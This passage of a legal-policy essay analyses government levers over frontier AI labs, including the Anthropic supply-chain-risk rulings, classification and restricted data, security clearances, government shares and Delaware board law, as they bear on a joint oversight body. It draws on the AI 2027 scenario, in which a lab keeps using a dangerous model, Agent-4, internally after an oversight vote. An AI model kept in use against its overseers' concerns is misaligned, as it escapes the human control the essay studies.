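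Enforcement is also weaker than the word "binding" suggests. If OpenBrain had kept using Agent-4 after losing a vote and the Pentagon had sued for damages, the Pentagon would have struggled to put a dollar figure on the harm from a model that OpenBrain used only internally. The government would have had a stronger case if OpenBrain had lied. Under the False Claims Act, a company that bills the government while hiding a serious breach can owe three times the government's losses.

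### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about which uses of Claude a contract should allow. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work. In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

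Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance itself, because it couldn't see how the military used its models or shut them off after delivery.

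Hegseth objected that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over the military. His under secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call it for permission whenever it needed an exception. If a joint body's votes covered how the government uses companies' models, the body would give their executives at least that much say. A defense secretary who shared Hegseth's view would be very unlikely to sign the contract that created it.

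In his February 2026 ultimatum, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in addition to threatening to invoke the DPA. Anthropic refused his terms. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

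### Two designations under two statutes

The formal paperwork followed on March 3. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it against Anthropic | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency, for that agency |
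| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | Sensitive national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review it |
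| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. A joint body's vote couldn't replace the finding or the recommendation. Neither statute lets an official forbid contractors from dealing with a supplier on unrelated business.

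### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin froze the government's measures on March 26, less than a month after the two announcements. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech.

To prove retaliation in Lin's court, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on military AI, and Lin inferred the motive from the government's own statements. Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric. Michael had written in a four-page memo, the main justification for the designation,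 that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming more hostile "through the press".

Judge Lin also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

The government asked Lin to apply the more lenient test that courts use when an agency ends a contract or declines to award one. She refused because the government had gone well beyond managing its contracts. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to boycott it, which she considered an exercise of power over the public. She added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too.

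Lin also ruled that the designation didn't satisfy section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott. But Lin didn't require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and it could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position. The concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to change suppliers than to boycott one.

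### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. It concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work as needed.

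The two courts described some of these events differently. Lin noted that the refused requests in evidence came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment about the risk.

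The main legal disagreement in the D.C. Circuit was whether a supplier must intend harm. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, for any motive. It said that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

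Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute's wording and history as covering hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

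The wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older law says "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But Henderson's interpretation seems better, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and most readers wouldn't expect it to include a published contract term.

On the First Amendment, the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a term that the Pentagon considered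 essential. Henderson didn't reach this question because she thought the statute settled the case.

Lin had considered a similar argument and rejected it, partly because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing trouble. Anthropic's refusal explains fairly well why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for the boycott, which the D.C. Circuit wasn't reviewing.

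The judges also disagreed about timing. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Section 4713 lets an agency act first in an urgent case and hear from the supplier afterwards. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair opportunity to respond.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of a decision. Until one comes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and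 the work contractors do for it, even though the California designation failed.

### Unconstitutional conditions

Nobody has a right to a government contract, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't require people to give up constitutional rights to get or keep one. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), county officials in Kansas had ended a trash hauler's contract after he criticized them. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's needs as a customer. The government wanted Lin to use this lenient test.

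The doctrine also limits what a contract can demand. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide what the money paid for but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the program.

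The same distinction applies to a committee clause. The Pentagon can insist on a model without usage limits, because that defines the product it is buying, but it couldn't require a lab to stop campaigning for AI regulation or to let the committee approve the chief executive's essays. It is less clear whether a clause could give the committee approval over the lab's commercial releases. The government would argue that the clause protects the security of technology it depends on. The lab could reply that the clause controls what it publishes to everyone else, but that argument would succeed only if a court treated releasing a model as speech, which is unsettled.

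### Voting against the officials

If the officials on a joint body want to release a model to the military without usage limits and the lab's executives vote no, the government can buy from someone else. It can let the contract expire or, under most federal contracts, end it early for its own convenience and pay for the work done so far. It can also make the disputed term a condition of the next contract. Anthropic's own lawyer argued in May that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

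If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government can go further and exclude the lab under section 4713, provided officials can connect the vote to how the product will work for the agency. That would be easy if the lab had voted to keep a restriction on military use. A vote against releasing a consumer product would be much harder to present as a risk to the Pentagon's systems. Because the 2018 law applies to every agency head, several officials on the committee might each be able to exclude the lab from their own departments.

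The government can't order the lab's other customers to abandon it, and it can't punish the lab for criticizing the administration. But the vote may have less protection than the criticism. In *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a legislator's vote isn't protected speech because it exercises the power of the office. A court could apply the same reasoning to an executive's vote on a joint body. The executive's stated reasons, particularly those given in public, would be easier to defend as protected speech. The lab would then have to prove that officials acted because of its statements rather than its vote, and the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed on almost exactly that question.

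Unlawful pressure can still work if it does enough damage before a judge stops it. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a federal contract. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts and kept both of its limits, but a smaller lab with a seat on a joint body might have changed its vote under the same pressure.

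When it negotiates the clause, a lab could try to protect itself with terms saying that a dissenting vote is neither a breach nor evidence of a security risk, and that either side can leave after a fixed notice period. These terms probably couldn't stop an agency head from using section 4713, since officials usually can't bargain away powers that Congress gave them. But they would help the lab show that the government had known a "no" vote was possible and had once considered it acceptable.

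## Classification and security clearances

When a frontier lab takes on secret government work, officials gain another kind of power, because they decide what is classified and who may see it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. But most of officials' power over secrets depends on the lab's agreement to work for the government, and very little of it covers what the lab does with its own model.

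### What the president can classify

The main rules for classifying information come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets four conditions. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must belong to a listed category, such as weapons or technology related to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

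A dangerous frontier model would probably meet the third and fourth conditions. But if a lab trained it with its own money for its own customers, it fails the second, so the president can't classify it simply by declaring it a threat. Export controls don't change this, because the order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the Commerce Department didn't originate the model.

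The president could amend the order to delete the second condition, but this would achieve little by itself. Classification works mainly because the people who see secrets have signed agreements to protect them. A lab engineer who never signed one has no duty under an executive order. The Espionage Act can apply to outsiders, but courts have generally limited it to defense information that the government has closely held.

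A model that a lab builds for the Pentagon under contract is information produced for the government, so officials can classify it. If the lab's staff create something under the contract that they believe should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Officials can also classify their own test results while the lab goes on selling the model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Energy Department nuclear specialists had been testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. If the results of such tests are classified, a lab's directors without security clearances might have to decide on a release without hearing why officials opposed it.

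A joint body couldn't classify anything by vote, because only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can classify information. The executive order on classification also forbids them to do so to restrain competition. If executives from one lab voted to make a rival's safety results secret, and an official followed their advice, the rival could challenge the decision on that ground within the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, but the order gives it no right to sue.

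### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

Nuclear secrets follow a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and their use in producing energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*

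The main court test came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. Officials decided that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

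Courts presume that a ban on speech before publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked the technical parts of Morland's article. He pointed out that the Pentagon Papers were historical, that the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute prohibited their publication.

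Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. His main reason for the injunction was that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which he considered worse than the serious damage to free speech from wrongly silencing the magazine. He also wrote that he could have issued the injunction without the statute, because the harm was likely to be direct, immediate and irreparable. A government lawyer trying to stop a lab from publishing a dangerous model's weights would cite that passage.

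The *Progressive* case would be weak support, however. The magazine soon argued that the key concepts were already public, as the Wisconsin district court's second *Progressive* opinion (1979) recounts. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Other publications printed the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979 (MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). No appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

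Zhang and Henderson apply the Act to AI by asking whether the developer can filter what a model reveals. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can block dangerous answers, the restricted data might be limited to answers that explain how to build a bomb. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses that control, so the weights themselves might be restricted data. They see a high chance of liability even when a model has only combined public sources.

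That seems too confident because it relies heavily on one trial judge's preliminary ruling. The government would also have to show that the lab intended the information to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe it would. But labs have publicly warned that their models could help people build nuclear weapons, and the government could use those warnings as evidence.

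The attorney general can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act, which could block a release. But this power covers only nuclear information, so a lab could remove that information or improve its filters and then release the model. The Act also restricts communicating the data, which a lab doesn't do merely by training a model. It would have given officials little help with OpenBrain's internal use of Agent-4, whose danger had nothing to do with bomb designs. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, rated the government's use of the Act to license frontier models as "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation.

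A House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for nuclear risks, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The largest developers would have to give the department access. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill counts a model's generation of restricted data as an "AI nuclear incident". But an aide to Maloy told KSL that the program was research and was "not putting guardrails" on AI.

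Congress could go further and make dangerous AI research classified from the moment it is created, as it did with nuclear research in the 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that using such a law to block publication would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be harder than in the case over Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article, because a paper on training models more cheaply has many harmless uses, while a hydrogen bomb design has almost none.

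### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work in any field, including AI, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. An inventor can appeal an order to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. An inventor who deliberately violates an order can go to prison for up to two years.

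A lab can avoid a patent secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Labs already keep many of their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, because a patent would make them public. Even under a secrecy order, a lab could generally keep using the method to train models as long as it didn't reveal how the method worked.

### The security committee inside a cleared company

The rules for defense contractors with foreign owners provide the closest existing equivalent to a joint body inside a company. A company needs its own government clearance before it can handle classified information. It can't get one if foreign owners could use their influence to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work, unless the company accepts measures to prevent this. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), a federal regulation, sets out the available measures.

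| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Can't elect a director | The existing board, which certifies each year that the owner has no access to secrets |
| Security control agreement | Entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company | A board with at least one cleared outside director |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | A board on which the owner's representatives are a minority |
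| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Controls the company but gives up its votes | Cleared US citizens approved by the government, though the owner may keep a veto over matters such as mergers |

The special security agreement most resembles a joint body, because people chosen by the foreign owner sit on the board with people the government has approved. The owner appoints its own representatives, according to the archived government FAQ *Field Operations*. The owner or the company usually proposes the outside directors, and the government vets them. Outside directors must be US citizens who live in the country, hold a clearance and have no previous involvement with the company or its owner.

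Outside directors vote on the company's ordinary business and owe it the same duties as any other director. They also have a regulatory duty to protect the company from foreign influence, which can cause friction with the rest of the board (ISI Defense, *How FOCI Boards Work*). Owners can't easily remove a problematic outside director, who may complain to the government about improper control (Brower and Capito, 2025, *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*).

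The board must also set up a permanent Government Security Committee, made up of the outside directors and any cleared directors who are company officers. No government officials sit on it. The committee makes sure the company follows the security rules and investigates violations. Its chair must agree before management appoints or replaces the company's security officer. The committee could stop employees from sending classified designs to the foreign parent, but has no general power over products, prices or research.

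The government agency that oversees the clearance has more power than the committee. It approves the company's plan for controlling access to technology and can require any safeguard it believes necessary to protect classified information. If the company refuses, the agency can suspend its clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts, or revoke the clearance and make the company return all its classified material.

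These rules would require little from most frontier labs because Americans control them. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken investments from Gulf state funds, but a small stake with no right to a board seat might need only a board resolution. The government could still ask an American-owned lab to accept a similar committee as a condition of a contract. The committee could, for example, have a veto over the release of any model the lab trained for the government.

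The members of such a committee would be the company's own directors, so they could make decisions for the company without an outside body taking over the board's job. This would avoid one weakness of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. But the company would have to agree to the committee, and the directors would have to act in the company's interests even when officials wanted something else.

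### Choosing who is in the room

Officials have more control over who takes part in secret discussions. A lab employee needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside reviewers should generally defer to the agency's judgment. Someone who loses a clearance may be able to sue for a constitutional violation, such as retaliation for speech.

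If a joint body discussed classified evidence, officials could keep an executive out by refusing a clearance, which could change the result of a close vote. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 would have been a 4–4 tie if two members of the majority had lost their clearances and their seats.

A chief executive is particularly exposed to the loss of a clearance, because the senior manager of a cleared company must normally hold one too. In 1953, the Navy stopped letting William Greene, the general manager of a defense contractor, see secret work, and the company dismissed him. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a process that kept him from confronting his accusers. Contractors' employees can now usually get a hearing.

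When the White House in *AI 2027* wanted to replace OpenBrain's chief executive, it could have threatened his security clearance. OpenBrain might have kept him by moving its classified work to a subsidiary with a different manager, if the government accepted that arrangement.

The operating manual also requires contractors to request clearances for as few people as necessary and not to build up a reserve of cleared staff. The scenario's demand that everyone working on OpenBrain's models hold a clearance therefore makes sense only if they all need access to classified information, for example because the government has classified the models. Foreign researchers could then get limited access only in rare cases, and never to top secret information.

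Secrecy can also put labs without a seat on the joint body at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers were largely left out. A lab that hasn't seen the rules can't easily argue that officials misapplied them. If the lab sued, the government might invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

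A lab doesn't need a clearance to train a model or release it to the public. OpenBrain could have given up its clearance, returned the government's files and kept using Agent-4, as long as the model wasn't classified and didn't contain nuclear secrets. It would have lost its classified contracts, but a lab with enough private customers could do without that revenue.

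## Government shares in companies and the rights of shareholders

A lab can give up its clearance more easily than it can get rid of a shareholder. Ordinary shares come with votes, and a special class of shares can come with a veto. If the government held such shares in a frontier lab, it would have a legal right to take part in the lab's decisions even if it bought nothing from the lab. The government had announced about 30 deals for stakes in companies when the Council on Foreign Relations published *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. But a lab's existing shareholders can go to court if the directors give away too much control.

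### US Steel, Intel and AIG

In June 2025, President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the government received a golden share, a special share whose holder can veto specified company decisions. He could demand this because section 721 of the DPA lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, and President Biden had already blocked this one. The government can veto cuts to Nippon Steel's promised investment, a change of name or headquarters, plant closures, and moving production or jobs abroad, as PublicSource reported. The share can't be sold and brings the government no money, according to media reports cited by the law firm Cravath.

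US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to Trump himself and passes them to the Treasury and Commerce departments when he leaves office, according to Newsio (2025). In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) named an under secretary of commerce to exercise some of these powers. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the company's board. Officials on a joint body who took similar seats at a lab might need waivers, because conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from government work that affects the finances of a company they serve as directors.

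The veto can work without a formal vote. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that Trump would use the golden share to block it.

A golden share in a lab could require the government's consent for decisions such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. But the government can impose conditions under section 721 of the Defense Production Act only when a foreign investor is involved, and only to address risks that the foreign investment creates. A Gulf state fund's small stake in a lab would hardly justify a general veto over the lab's models.

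On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later, and on August 22 Intel's board agreed to give the Commerce Department 9.9% of the company's shares. In return, the government would release $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes chipmaking in the United States. That came to about $20.47 a share, when the market price was nearly $25. The government also got a warrant to buy another 4.9% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business within five years.

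The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions, so it has less formal say at Intel than at US Steel. But it still has plenty of influence because, as The D&O Diary (2026) points out, it is also Intel's regulator, funder and customer.

The government took far more control of the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG up to $85 billion under an emergency lending law, and in exchange the government demanded stock with 79.9% of the votes. Three trustees held the stock for the Treasury. Officials also made AIG replace its chief executive. AIG's board accepted these terms because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

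| | AIG, 2008 | US Steel, 2025 | Intel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needed | An emergency loan | Approval of a foreign takeover | Grants it had already won |
| What the government received | Stock with 79.9% of the votes | One golden share | 9.9% of the shares and a warrant |
| Its say in decisions | Control of shareholder votes | Vetoes and one director | Votes that follow the board, no director |
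| Main statute involved | Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3) | DPA, section 721 | CHIPS Act |

Each company needed something that only the government could provide. In *AI 2027*, the White House couldn't replace OpenBrain's chief executive the way officials replaced AIG's, because OpenBrain didn't need a rescue. A real lab might still agree to a golden share if it wanted a large contract or feared another export-control letter.

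### The legal basis for government stakes

The Defense Department has also bought stakes in companies, including 15% of the rare-earth miner MP Materials and $1 billion in a missile business owned by L3Harris. It has never clearly stated its legal authority to do so. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) reports that the White House budget office asked Congress for that authority early in Trump's second term and didn't get it. When senators asked about the legal basis at a hearing, a Pentagon official said the department's lawyers had worked on a justification, but wouldn't say when the senators would see it.

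The Pentagon has pointed to two sources of legal authority. One is section 303 of the DPA, which lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources and developing production capabilities. Press argues that this means contracts, loans and subsidies. He reasons that if it let the government acquire interests in companies, much of the DPA's old power to requisition property would have been unnecessary. This reasoning is not very strong, since buying shares from a willing company is quite different from seizing its property. But Press also points out that the president must certify a shortfall and notify Congress before using section 303, and that Congress must authorize any spending above $50 million. The president can waive these steps to avert a shortage, but Press found no sign that he had followed or waived them.

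The other source is a Pentagon fund for defense suppliers. In 2025, Congress gave it money for "investments", which might suggest buying shares, but that December Congress listed the ways the fund can spend its money and left out equity.

Section 303 would be an even weaker basis for a stake in a frontier lab. The president would have to certify that American industry couldn't reasonably be expected to meet defense needs in time. That is hard to argue about companies that raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors.

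Congress may soon settle part of this question. The Senate's version of the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 would let a Pentagon office buy stakes in companies, with limits on the size of the stakes and the industries involved. The House's Defense Production Act bill, H.R. 7688, would cap such stakes and drop the rule that Congress must authorize large section 303 spending, according to the Congressional Research Service.

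Companies that receive government money rarely sue over it, and taxpayers generally can't. Press suggests that competitors might be able to. If the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and awarded it a contract, a rival lab that had bid for the work could protest that the Pentagon had a financial interest in the winner.

### Proposals for a stake in a frontier lab

As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that the government had taken a stake in a frontier lab, but several people had proposed it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching the idea to officials. Trump said that month that a public stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, paid in stock.

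In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman proposed that every leading American lab give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth (Tom's Hardware). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as "very preliminary". Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration, an unnamed source told Reuters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

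These proposals are meant to share the profits of AI. A 5% holding wouldn't give the government much control, though Sanders's 50% would if the stock carried votes. Even a small stake could affect how officials on a joint body behave. An official who voted to delay a model would be voting to reduce the value of a government asset. If only one lab had given the government shares, its rivals would have good reason to distrust every vote that went against them.

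The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI's plan might need an act of Congress. This seems likely because agencies generally need statutory authority even to accept a gift, and paying dividends from the Treasury would require an appropriation.

### Delaware law on giving away the board's power

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs how their boards can share power. (xAI's parent, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation and follows different rules.) Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute, the board manages the company or directs its management unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. An ordinary contract isn't part of the charter, which is a problem for a committee like the one in *AI 2027*.

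The leading recent case is *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). The investment bank Moelis & Company had signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his approval for 18 categories of decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster struck down the approval rights because they left the board unable to do much without the founder's permission. He noted that the company could have given the founder most of what he wanted by issuing him a golden share, because the share's terms would have been part of the charter.

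Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware changed the law within five months. Under the new section 122(18), a company can agree with a current or prospective shareholder not to take certain actions without the approval of "one or more persons or bodies". The company must receive something in return, and the contract can't include anything that would be illegal in a charter. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. It didn't decide whether he was right about section 141(a).

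The new section could make a joint body much easier to create. If the government owned a few shares in a lab, or was about to buy some, the lab's board could sign a contract requiring the committee's approval for every new model. The board wouldn't need a shareholder vote, and the wording seems to allow a committee whose members own no shares.

OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* doesn't qualify, because the Defense Department is OpenBrain's customer and not its shareholder. Delaware courts allow commercial contracts to restrict a company heavily, as when a bank forbids a borrower to sell its main assets. A clause about models that OpenBrain builds for the department would probably be acceptable on the same basis. But a committee that decides what OpenBrain does with all its models looks much more like a transfer of the board's job, and a shareholder would have a fair chance of getting a court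 to strike down the arrangement. OpenBrain could avoid most of this risk by selling the department a single share, if the department had authority to buy one.

A charter amendment would be even safer. This usually requires a shareholder vote, but some charters let the board issue a new class of preferred stock without one. US Steel had no difficulty because Nippon Steel was buying the whole company and had agreed to the terms.

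### Directors who follow a committee's vote

Even if the contract is valid, the directors still have duties to the company. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, not their own. In *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a contract can't require directors to act in a way that limits these duties.

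Courts rarely second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest and have considered a decision properly. Suppose a joint body votes to pause a model. If the lab's directors study the reasons, weigh the lost revenue against the danger and the consequences of angering the government, and agree to the pause, a shareholder would probably lose a lawsuit against them. The lawsuit would be more likely to succeed if the directors treated the vote as settling the matter and never discussed it.

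Most charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders who want money have to show disloyalty or bad faith. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the rival labs' leaders promise not to sue over the loss of their computing power, but they can't make that promise for their shareholders, who could argue that the leaders were disloyal because they traded company property for places in the merged project. Delaware law also requires a shareholder vote before a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, which might apply to a lab that owned little besides its datacenters. The leaders would be better off if the president ordered the transfer under the DPA, which shields companies from liability for obeying its orders.

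OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies this duty as long as some person of sound judgment would approve of the decision. Such a board could defend an expensive pause fairly easily. It could also defend refusing to pause, or refusing to release a model that the committee wanted released, so this wider discretion doesn't particularly favor the committee.

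Shareholders can sue over this balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company. Once its shares are listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Two percent of OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the operating company through a special right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, although the foundation held only about 26% of the shares at the time. On safety and security questions, those directors must ignore shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

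The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In 2025 its members included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, but no serving officials. The foundation could agree to use the committee's power to block releases in line with a joint body's votes.

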